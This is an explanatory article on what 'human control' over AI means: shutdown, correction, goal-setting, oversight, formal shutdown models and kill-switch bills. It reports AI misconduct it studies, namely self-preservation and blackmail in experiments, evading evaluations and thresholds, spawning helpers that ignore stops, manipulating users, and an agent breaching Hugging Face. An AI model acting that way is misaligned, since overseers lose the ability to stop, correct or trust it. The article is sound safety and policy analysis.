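# What "human control" over AI means in safety research and in policy

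## What a claim of human control has to specify

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) roughly means that people decide what AI systems do and can step in when something goes wrong. Governments, AI developers, campaigners and researchers all ask for it, but they do not all mean the same thing. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a statement that contains the sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most advanced ones of the day. The statement does not define control, so it is unclear what would make that sentence true or false.

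The statement that AI must remain under human control is a demand, so it cannot be false. But the word "remain" assumes that AI is under human control now, which is a factual claim that someone could check. Not everyone accepts it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions writers who hold that people never had control and so cannot lose it. The paper's own complaint is that even authors who discuss "loss of control" at length seldom establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which is one definition among several.

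The word "control" had several meanings before anyone applied it to AI. The definitions that Chin and colleagues collect include a military one, in which control is the authority a commander exercises over some of the activities of subordinate organisations. In control engineering, the aim is to make a system's output behave as desired by manipulating its input. A commander whose orders go astray still has control in the military sense because he still has the authority, but an engineer whose thermostat sends the right signal to a broken boiler does not have control in the engineering sense. A minister and an engineer could therefore disagree about whether the same AI system is under control without either misusing the word.

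### Five blanks

Suppose a hospital buys its supplies using an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. The agent reads the stock records, forecasts how many gloves and syringes the wards will need, compares suppliers' offers, places orders and pays the invoices. A developer trained the underlying model, a software vendor built it into a purchasing product, and the hospital wrote the agent's instructions. The hospital's director tells her board that the agent is under human control.

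Her claim leaves five blanks: who controls, what they control, what they can do, when they can do it, and how reliably.

A claim of human control first has to specify who has the control. The director may mean her buyers, her IT department or herself. The vendor can also change the product, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. If the vendor can alter the agent's behaviour overnight without telling the hospital, people do control the agent, but not the people the board has in mind. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. The leaders' statement leaves the same question open on a larger scale. Its English text uses only the adjective "human", while the accompanying Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026),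 gives the aim as keeping the most advanced models "ihmiskunnan hallinnassa", under the control of humankind. A model that only its developer can direct is under human control, but it would be odd to describe it as under humankind's. Humankind could still be a controller, since Chin and colleagues allow that a group without any central decision-maker can set goals and reach them (their example is Nicolas Bourbaki, the collective of mathematicians who wrote under one name). But a claim that names humankind has to specify the institutions through which it would act.

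A claim of human control also has to specify whether the thing under control is the model, the running agent, a decision or an outcome. The model is the trained program, and copies of it may be running in a thousand other organisations. The running agent is one of those copies, with its own instructions, passwords and access to the hospital's bank account. A decision is a particular order for 4,000 boxes of gloves, and the outcome is whether the wards have gloves on Monday. Controlling one of these does not guarantee control over the others. The buyers could cancel every bad order the agent placed and the wards could still run out. A hospital with three months of gloves in its basement has a good deal of control over the outcome even in a week when it has none over the agent. Chin and colleagues think that writers on AI often blur this distinction by implying, without showing how, that losing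 control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. The leaders' statement makes a smaller shift, from "frontier AI models" in the title to "AI" in the sentence. If the hospital's agent runs on a modest model, the sentence covers it but the title does not.

Claims of human control most often specify what the controller can do, but they differ on what that is. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), humans need the capacity to direct AI actions, oversee them, intervene in them and override them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised a narrower power, in the form of shutdown mechanisms, when they signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. A power that exists on paper may also be unusable. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*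 (2026), an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If the hospital has dismissed its buyers and let its supplier contracts lapse, its director can still switch the agent off, but she won't.

A claim of human control has to specify whether people exercise it in design, during operation or afterwards. The hospital can set the agent a spending limit before it places any orders, block an order as it happens, or return the goods the following week. Singapore's AI Safety Institute sorts its principles for managing the risks of AI agents by stage, in a companion to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its task needs, belongs to design and development. Interruptibility and human oversight are separate principles that belong to operation. Researchers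 disagree about how much of this counts as control. The definition in *HCAI* covers a system from design to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "control" for tools that make a system behave as desired after its development, often through monitoring and intervention. A developer's careful choice of training data is therefore part of human control under the first definition but precedes it under the second.

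Finally, a claim of human control has to specify reliability, which such claims usually omit. Chin and colleagues do not set a required level, because what counts as reliable depends on the goal and the setting, but they insist that success by luck is not control. One of their examples is equipment with a 95% uptime target. That would be tolerable for a printer, but if the equipment were the only means of stopping an AI purchasing agent, there would be no way to stop the agent for about 18 days a year.

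A percentage is also of little use unless the test conditions resemble the conditions that matter, which is hard to ensure with AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that AI systems finding loopholes in evaluations is now a leading concern among the people who build them. It also reports that researchers have observed AI systems attempting self-preservation and blackmail in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances. One of its research priorities is tests that models cannot distinguish from real settings. These laboratory findings are not forecasts of how agents will behave in ordinary use, but they do mean that a stop button that worked in every drill has been shown to work only against the behaviour the agent showed in drills.

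A fully specified version of the director's claim might read, "Our buyers can cancel any order the agent places until the supplier ships it, and they did so in time in 49 of 50 unannounced drills last year." The board could check whether this is true and ask what happened in the drill where the buyers failed.

### Five senses

In safety research and in policy, people who say "human control" usually have one of five things in mind. Applied to the hospital's managers, they come to this:

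- Shutdown ability requires that the managers can halt the agent, including all its copies, when they decide to.
- Correction requires that they can change how the agent buys while it stays in use, by retraining it, patching it or rolling it back to an earlier version.
- Goal-setting requires that they decide what the agent is trying to achieve, whether the lowest cost or the fewest shortages, and can change it.
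- Oversight of individual actions requires that a person approves particular orders, or watches them and can block them.
- Meaningful human control, a standard from the debate over autonomous weapons, would require that people's judgement governs the purchases on which patients' safety depends and that identifiable people answer for them.

The last of these is the least natural fit for a hospital store room, but writers on AI in general have adopted it. In *Human-controllable AI* (2025), it involves accountability as well as operational authority over a system. A hospital whose managers could stop, correct, direct and watch the agent would still lack this kind of control if a ward ran out of blood bags and nobody was accountable.

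Each sense of "human control" mainly specifies what the controller can do and leaves the other details largely open. If the board is told "we can shut it down," it still has to ask who "we" are and how fast they can do it.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight of individual actions often distinguish a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop". A person is in the loop if the system must wait for that person to act. For example, an agent drafts an order, but the order isn't placed until a buyer approves it. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself and the person can intervene. In that case, the agent places the order at once, and a buyer watching a screen can cancel it.

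Being in the loop is the stronger arrangement on paper, but how much control it gives in practice depends largely on how much time the person has for each decision. If the agent drafts 600 orders a day and one buyer approves them all in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. She can check that the quantity looks normal, but she probably cannot find out whether a new supplier's sterile dressings are sterile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three things people need if safety is to rest on their intervention: enough knowledge to see that something is wrong, time to react, and a practical way to halt or limit the system. A buyer who has none of these, or only the last, has nominal control, meaning that she is formally in charge but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change what happens.

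The same passage also gives a reason to leave people out of most decisions. Effective control need not mean approving every action by hand, since limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of it. The hospital might let small orders from known suppliers go through without review and hold anything large or unusual for a buyer, who would then have twenty orders a day to check and time to telephone someone about them. On this view, control is a property of the whole arrangement, including the thresholds and the staff who answer the alarm at night, and putting a human into the chain of decisions does not establish it. The view is persuasive, but it requires the board to trust whoever chose the thresholds, and an agent could get past them by splitting one large order into ten small ones.

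### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

The five senses describe what people want to be able to do. The usual starting point for how they might secure it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses the "control problem" that the makers of machines far more capable than people would face. Bostrom compared it to an employer's problem of getting an employee to carry out the employer's wishes. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the makers cannot solve this problem by watching how the machine behaves. That leaves two families of methods.

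Capability control means limiting what an AI system can do so that it cannot pose a threat whatever its motivations, as *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains. Bostrom's methods include boxing the system (minimizing its contact with the outside world), stunting it (limiting its abilities or information), giving it incentives to cooperate, and setting tripwires, which are hidden tests that lead to a shutdown if the system does something prohibited. The hospital could box its agent by letting it contact only approved suppliers, and stunt it by withholding patient records. For a tripwire, the hospital could invent a supplier who offers the agent a kickback, and freeze the agent if it accepts.

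The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines motivation selection as influencing what the AI wants to do. Using "wants" here doesn't require a theory of machine feelings. People say that a company wants higher profits, and Chin and colleagues treat AI systems that show enough goal-directed behaviour in the same functional way. For the hospital, motivation selection would mean an agent whose training has led it to aim at well-stocked wards and honest dealing, so that it would turn down the kickback even with no tripwire in place.

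Both routes have known weaknesses. A perfectly boxed purchasing agent could not purchase anything, and the reading group's summary notes that any AI must interact with the world to be useful. The group's notes also include the worry that capability control only delays the problem, because someone less careful will build an unconstrained system that overtakes the constrained one. They allow that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained system might be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one that shared its makers' goals. With motivation selection, it is hard to know whether it has worked. A year of honest purchasing could come from an honest agent, or from a dishonest one that had not yet met an offer worth taking or had worked out when the auditors were looking. This worry motivates a research programme called "AI control", which uses "control" more narrowly than anyone quoted so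 far, to mean measures intended to keep outcomes acceptable even if a model works against its operators.

People might seek any of the five senses of control by either route. To secure shutdown ability, the hospital can keep the agent's passwords where staff can revoke them, or it can rely on a model whose training has left it with no inclination to resist shutdown. To secure oversight of individual actions, it can have the bank refuse any payment that lacks a buyer's signature, or use an agent that reliably asks first. Managers can pursue even goal-setting through outside limits, by handing over only the tools and budget that serve the goal they have chosen, although it looks like a matter of motivation alone.

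Some people who think the whole problem is overrated are also confident that humans will stay in control by one of these two routes, stopping an AI or correcting it. The reading group's summary quotes two of them. Brian Clegg, in a mostly favourable review of Bostrom's book, doubted that turning an AI off should be so hard, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Kevin Kelly expected engineers to change the principles governing any AI whose decisions society disliked, as they would fix any other engineering fault.

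## Control as the power to stop or correct a system

Clegg wanted the power to stop a machine, while Kelly expected to have the power to correct one, and people can have either power without the other. If the hospital can cancel its purchasing agent at any time but has no say in how the vendor trains it, the hospital can stop the agent but not correct it. If the hospital can retrain the agent as it likes, it can correct the agent, but it still can't stop it in practice if it would run out of blood bags two days after switching it off.

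### The case for an off-switch

The best reason for wanting the ability to shut a system down before any other kind of control is that people can use it without agreeing about values or understanding the system. A hospital's finance director may want its AI purchasing agent to buy cheap gloves and the head nurse may want thick ones, but both want the agent off if it starts paying invoices from a company that doesn't exist. Working out why a large model did something is difficult even for its developer, but a person can shut it down without knowing why.

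Stopping a system also limits the damage, because a fault does no further harm once the system is off. If the alarm turns out to be false, the hospital can switch the agent on again and has lost only a morning's orders. Staff can also rehearse by trying to switch the agent off on a quiet Sunday, whereas it is much harder to think of a drill that would show whether the agent has good values. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, a theoretical paper on shutdown, add that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down. Stopping it therefore gives people time to use every other kind of control.

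Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives who has sponsored a bill on the subject, argues for building an off switch early. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. He also cited polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to keep the ability to slow or shut off their most powerful systems, though support is probably that broad because the idea commits people to very little.

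### What stopping a system takes

These arguments concern the moment when someone presses the stop button. Before that, people have to notice the problem, decide to act and have the authority to do so. Afterward, every copy of the system has to stop, and the people who relied on it have to manage without it.

Harm is hard to notice when it looks like ordinary work, such as a ledger entry for a payment to a fake supplier. OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days during their attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to an opinion piece on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

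Someone deciding whether to stop a system has to judge, usually on partial information, whether the trouble is worse than the interruption. Suppose a night-shift clerk sees that an AI agent has made forty unusual payments and can't tell whether they are fraud or payments to a new supplier. If she stops the agent and is wrong, her colleagues will blame her for the empty shelves, but probably nobody will blame her if she waits until morning.

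The person overseeing an AI system may also lack the authority to stop or correct it, which people far removed from those affected can hold instead. In June 2026, export controls from the US Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new models from the AI developer Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Neither the developer nor its customers made that decision.

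Stopping every copy of a simple system is easy. Carey and Everitt warn that "just pull the plug" may fail with more advanced systems, which may have handed their work to other agents that carry on without them. If the hospital's agent has set up a second agent to follow up on late deliveries, switching off the first leaves the second running.

People most easily forget that they will have to manage without the service. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, where a sudden switch-off could be dangerous. They think shutdown should ideally mean that the system stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly. Companies that rely on AI models also worry about continuity, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported when Lieu introduced his bill. The hospital could prepare by keeping two buyers on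 staff and a list of suppliers' telephone numbers, but that costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Without this preparation, the clerk has even more reason to wait until morning.

### How much harm happens before the stop

If harmful actions come at a steady rate, the number that happen before a stop is:

harmful actions = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to execute)

Suppose the hospital's agent starts paying fake invoices at 30 an hour. Staff take six hours to notice, an hour and a half to decide what to do and half an hour to shut the agent down. The table changes one of these numbers at a time. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

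| Case | Payments per hour | Hours to notice | Hours to decide | Hours to execute | Fake invoices paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 240 |
| The switch works instantly | 30 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 225 |
| The clerk may act without asking her manager | 30 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 210 |
| An alarm flags odd payments within half an hour | 30 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Nobody notices for four days | 30 | 96 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2,940 |
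| The agent works ten times as fast | 300 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2,400 |

A perfect off-switch saves only 15 of the 240 payments, because noticing takes three-quarters of the time. With the faster agent, staff would have to notice, decide and act within 48 minutes to keep the loss at 240 payments.

People can also slow a system while they decide what to do. If the clerk could limit the agent to three payments an hour as soon as she noticed the trouble, the total would fall from 240 to 186. She would also need less courage to do this, because slowing the agent does not empty any shelves.

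Assuming a steady rate is optimistic. If the agent recruited helpers and its rate started at 30 payments an hour and doubled every two hours, it would make about 1,300 payments in the same eight hours. Noticing three hours sooner would cut that to about 400, compared with a cut from 240 to 150 at a steady rate. The formula also treats all actions as equally harmful. If the first harmful action is the disastrous one, such as deleting the only copy of the patients' records, stopping the agent afterward is too late to limit that harm.

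In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed human-controlled kill switches for AI agents, while its co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and asked for continuous automated monitoring, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported. The arithmetic supports spending any additional money on monitoring, but a switch is still necessary because without one the time to execute a stop is unlimited.

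### A formal model of shutdown

The arithmetic also depends on the system doing nothing to prevent the stop. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI wrote in its preliminary report of July 2026, quoted in The Citizen, that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Carey and Everitt ask what conditions an AI system and the person in charge of it must meet for an off-switch to protect that person.

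Their running example is a highly competent future chatbot whose training has aimed at maximising the time a person spends talking to it. It might manipulate the person into not ending the conversation, or open a new chat window after the person has ended it. Carey and Everitt describe such cases with a causal model, a set of variables in which fixed rules determine everything except the AI's own decisions. A "shutdown problem" is a model that contains this chain:

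D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the AI does before anyone asks it to stop. H is the person's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the AI's decision about whether to comply. S is whether the AI and any agents it has created have shut down, and S = 0 means that they have. U is how well things turn out for the person, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can represent an AI that tries to comply but can't because agents it created don't obey. A policy is a complete rule for the AI's decisions, and it is "beneficial" if the expected value of U is at least 0.

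They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI certainly shuts down if the person asks. The notation do(H = 0) means that the request occurs whatever led up to it, so the condition also covers requests that the person would never ordinarily have made.
- Vigilance: the AI's conduct leaves the person in a position to ask for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, and the person does ask. Asking too often is allowed.
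- Caution: the expected value of U if the AI shuts down is at least 0. This stops the AI from making itself indispensable.

The hospital that dismissed its buyers shows why the list includes caution. Its director never asks for a shutdown, but she is vigilant by the definition because stopping would be worse. Even if the agent were perfectly obedient, she would still have no reason to switch it off. Money the agent has already lost can also count against caution, since switching it off does not recover the payments.

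Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient AI shuts down. The person therefore does at least as well on average as if the AI had always stopped. Because the AI is also cautious, always stopping would leave them no worse than neutral on average.

The second property they define is "shutdown alignment", which means that the AI shuts down whenever stopping is better for the person, whether or not anyone asks it to. This suits situations in which nobody can watch the AI all the time, and together with caution it also guarantees a beneficial result. Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned. The converse holds only in a weaker form and under certain conditions. The most interesting condition is that the AI is uncertain about what the person values.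 An AI that can't be sure when the person would want it to stop has to let the person make an informed decision, and then comply with it.

Both properties can lead to a good outcome, but they differ in what would happen if the person changed their mind. Carey and Everitt call a policy "non-obstructive" if the person would still do at least as well as under a shutdown after given changes in their values and behaviour. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the person as vigilant as before. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee this. In the chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of the instruction. It shuts down every time it should, and the user gets a good outcome without having control. But if the user came to care only about the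 chatbot doing as it was told, the policy would have an expected value of −1, against 0 for a shutdown.

The proofs require the person to be vigilant with probability one, though the person need not be rational in general and may raise false alarms. Carey and Everitt say that a single lapse would leave possible worlds in which the person is worse off for failing to control the AI. If the hospital's buyers asked for a stop in 49 out of 50 cases that needed one, they would not meet this requirement. Whether a stop is needed depends on how the AI will behave, so even an attentive person can fail to be vigilant if the AI has kept them uninformed. For this reason, Carey and Everitt treat shutdown instructability as a joint property of an AI and a particular person, so an agent that is safe with an experienced buyer may not be safe with a less experienced one.

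Carey and Everitt also examine methods that other researchers had proposed for designing such an AI, and find that none of them reliably works:

- Utility indifference gives the AI a compensating reward if someone tells it to stop, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the instruction. The AI then has no reason to prepare for a stop, and it may create helpers that ignore one.
- Causal indifference has the AI plan both for a stop and for no stop, as if its own conduct could not affect which of them happens. This deals with the helpers but gives the AI no reason to keep the person properly informed.
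- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the AI learn what the person wants and pursue that. Such an AI may ignore instructions if the person is not fully rational or if it started with wrong assumptions about the person's values.

Their own method maximises reward subject to the three conditions. It works in the model, but it needs the person's true values as an input, because vigilance and caution depend on them. They point out that anyone who could supply those values could build an AI that pursued them, and would have much less need to instruct it. They hope that approximations will be enough, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan in front of the person, or training that favours small and reversible actions.

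### Correcting a system that stays in use

An agent that is switched off can do no harm, but it is also of no use. People who want to keep using an agent can correct it in several ways.

A patch changes the software around the model. The vendor might add a line to the agent's instructions, filter its orders or remove one of its permissions. This can be done in minutes, but the model itself does not change, and the fault may reappear elsewhere. Retraining adjusts the model itself using additional data. It can correct faults that no patch would catch, but it takes longer and can disrupt behaviour that was fine. A rollback puts an earlier version back into service. It helps only if that version did not have the fault, and it loses any improvements in the newer one. In a recall, the developer withdraws a faulty version from everyone who has it and replaces it when a sound one is ready.

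The power to correct a system matters because the first specification of a task is usually wrong. The hospital tells its agent to buy at the lowest cost, and the agent buys dressings that expire in three weeks. The managers change the goal to the fewest shortages, and the agent buys so many syringes that boxes are left in the corridor. Even careful managers find out what they meant by "good purchasing" partly by seeing purchases they dislike, and suppliers and wards change in the meantime. Managers who can only stop the agent have to choose each time between a flawed agent and no agent, and as the agent gets more useful they will put up with bigger flaws. Being able to fix the agent also makes it easier to admit that something is wrong, which should shorten the time they take to decide.

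The managers can stop the agent once they know the dressings are bad, but to correct it they also need to know why it bought them. The cause could be the instruction to minimise cost, a wrong date in a supplier's catalogue, a forecast that overstates demand, or something the model learned in training. If they guess wrong, they will change something that worked and leave the fault in place. They then have to check that the repair works, and a model that can tell a test from real use may pass the test and go on as before.

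The system also has to accept the change. Carey and Everitt explain why it might not. An AI with a long-term objective is more likely to achieve it if it goes on pursuing it, so it may have an incentive to keep its objective as it is. People can cut a machine's electricity without its cooperation, but an agent that can edit its own files could undo a patch. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible". Carey and Everitt quote the definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, under which a corrigible system:

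- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage;
- preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

Shutdown instructability covers most of this list, but not all of it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person would still, on balance, want it to continue. They expect that solving the problem for a single yes-or-no instruction is the key to solving it for corrections in general. That seems optimistic, because a system can obey "stop" in only one way but can half-obey "stop buying dressings that expire too soon" in many.

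Correction can also go wrong when the system does not resist it, because a system that anyone can correct is only as good as the person correcting it. For example, the vendor's overnight patch might make the agent favour the vendor's business partners. Carey and Everitt similarly argue that designers have to limit what users can make a system do, because some users will make harmful requests. Developers can also be tempted to release a system too early because they expect to correct it later, which is tolerable with gloves but less so where the first mistake is very harmful.

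### What publishing a model's weights does to correction

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so every user's request passes through those servers and the developer can replace the model for everyone overnight. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy.

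Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer stop or correct the copies people have downloaded. It can release an improved version, but it can't make anyone install it. It can't roll back or delete copies on other people's machines, and taking down the original download doesn't remove them. People who have copies can also retrain them, and some will do so to remove safeguards.

Whoever runs a copy may still control it. If the hospital runs a published model on its own machines, no vendor can change the agent without telling the board, and the hospital's engineers can retrain it. The hospital then has more power to correct its agent than it would as the customer of a closed service, provided it can afford the engineers. A fraudster who downloads the same file gains the same power. This arrangement works tolerably for faults that hurt the person running the copy, who has good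 reason to fix them, but badly for faults that hurt other people.

### Off-switches in legislation

The United States has no federal law requiring an off-switch, but legislators have tried to create such a requirement. In an early attempt, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it the following month. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The developer would also have had to describe in detail the conditions for a shutdown, taking into account the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

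The bill defined a full shutdown as halting the training of the model, the model itself where it was "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, so a downloaded or stolen copy would have counted as a derivative outside the developer's control. The developer could therefore have carried out a full shutdown while thousands of copies kept running. The limit is understandable, because without it the clause might have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of large models. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft also required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources in use for training an advanced model. That would have let them stop a new training run outside the developer's control, but not a finished copy on somebody's own machines.

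In July 2026, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The $100 million threshold appears again, this time for the cost of the computing power used in development. To be covered, a company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that only published weights would fall outside this definition, although the department would have to consider how developers release weights when it updated the definition. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an item on his website,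 Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because models whose developers keep the weights to themselves were already hacking other companies without authorisation.

Despite its name, the House bill also covers correction. The department would have to consider graduated measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These measures address the problem of the clerk who is afraid to press the stop button. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives a stop button to the person overseeing a particular high-risk system, whereas the House bill applies to the company that runs the model for everyone.

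Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act in an emergency. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no shutdown button or direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so that the model could run again, and officials would check that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

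However, the government would be slow to find out, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. At the invented rate of 30 fake invoices an hour, an agent that kept running for 15 days would pay 10,800 of them. The order is better understood as a backup for when a company refuses to use its own switch.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a related criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing what the rule requires and no more. He is probably right about speed. His second worry is weaker for off-switches than for other safety measures, because companies can hardly compete on a feature that customers hope will never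 be used.

The bill probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. The bill counts only incidents outside "structured testing", and according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. As of 26 November 2026 the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress sat in January.

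In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would leave the switch with the companies. On 16 September 2026 he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, which a single objection defeats, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Paul's question is fair for an open-ended mandate, but the thresholds in the House bill would exempt most such software.

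Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who can trigger a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The House bill answers all three questions, but its answer to the last is the weakest. An order would require a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, or a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system, outside testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Officials can count deaths, but to find that a system pursued an unintended goal, they would have to establish what the developer or the operator intended, and these may be two companies that wanted different things.

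## Control as setting the goals

The House bill's definition of loss of control implies that people can lose control of a system they could still switch off, if it pursues the wrong goal. By the same logic, people are in control of a system that pursues their goals, even if nobody is watching it or could step in.

People already use "control" in this sense when they talk about each other. A passenger can control where a car goes by giving instructions to a willing chauffeur, and she can fall asleep in the back seat and still get where she wanted to go. *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) describes this as a more indirect form of control than steering. The hospital's director has the same kind of control if she tells the purchasing agent to prevent shortages and it does. If the agent were working for the vendor's business partners instead, the power to cancel its orders one by one would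 give her little control, and using it would be tiring.

Choosing the right goal matters most when people have little other control. Nyholm quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot effectively interfere with a machine should make very sure it has the purpose they really want. A stop button has to work at the right moment, whereas a goal, good or bad, guides the system all the time. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Midas got exactly what he asked for, so a believable account of this kind of control also has to require that people can change their minds.

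### What people need in order to set and reach goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. In their account, a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody desires. It has to be plausibly attainable, so nobody is in control of winning the lottery. It also must not be something that would happen anyway, so humanity is not in control of the sunrise. Whoever sets a goal also needs a system for reaching it. For the hospital's managers, that system is the AI agent plus the stock records, the suppliers and the staff who unpack the boxes. The account then sets four requirements.

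The managers must be able to set the agent's goals and change them. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport. He can still have his holiday if he takes another road or books a later flight, but not if he insists on his original route. Low prices might be a sensible goal for the hospital until an epidemic starts and the wards need masks at any price. If the managers can't agree on a new goal, or the only person who knew how to rewrite the agent's instructions has retired, the agent will keep seeking low prices, and the managers will have lost control even though it hasn't disobeyed anyone.

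The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The agent reads the stock records, works out what to buy and buys it, then reads the records again to see what has changed. Any stage can fail. If nurses hoard gloves in their lockers, the records are wrong and the agent orders too many. If its forecast relies on summer figures, it decides badly in the flu season. If its orders end up in a supplier's spam folder, the wards still run out, even though it decided well.

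Even a working loop needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from Ross Ashby's work in cybernetics, and give the example of a heating system too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard. A system may also have capacity that it never uses. The hospital's agent might be able to trade with 400 suppliers but have permission to use only twelve. If a flood closes a warehouse that all twelve depend on, the agent still isn't allowed to buy gloves from the other 388.

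Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of the bank Wells Fargo, which was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for the number of accounts customers opened that they set up fake ones. If the hospital judged its agent by the number of empty shelves, the agent could get a perfect score by keeping one box on each. Parts can also interfere with each other. Two booksellers on Amazon used automatic pricing systems that reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million. If the hospital's pharmacy had its own purchasing agent, the two agents might bid against each other for the same syringes.

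Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. The limit of twelve suppliers helps prevent dishonest purchases but leaves the agent unable to cope with the flood. Chin and colleagues think this tension is common, because rules that keep the parts of a system working towards the same goal usually reduce what each part can do. They also cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to come with less in another.

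None of the four requirements explicitly includes a person watching the agent, since software can do the sensing, deciding and intervening. But meeting the first requirement still takes some human checking, because managers who never look at what the agent buys won't find out that their goal has become a bad one. They don't have to review individual orders, but someone has to visit the wards now and then.

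### Who is in control, and of which goal

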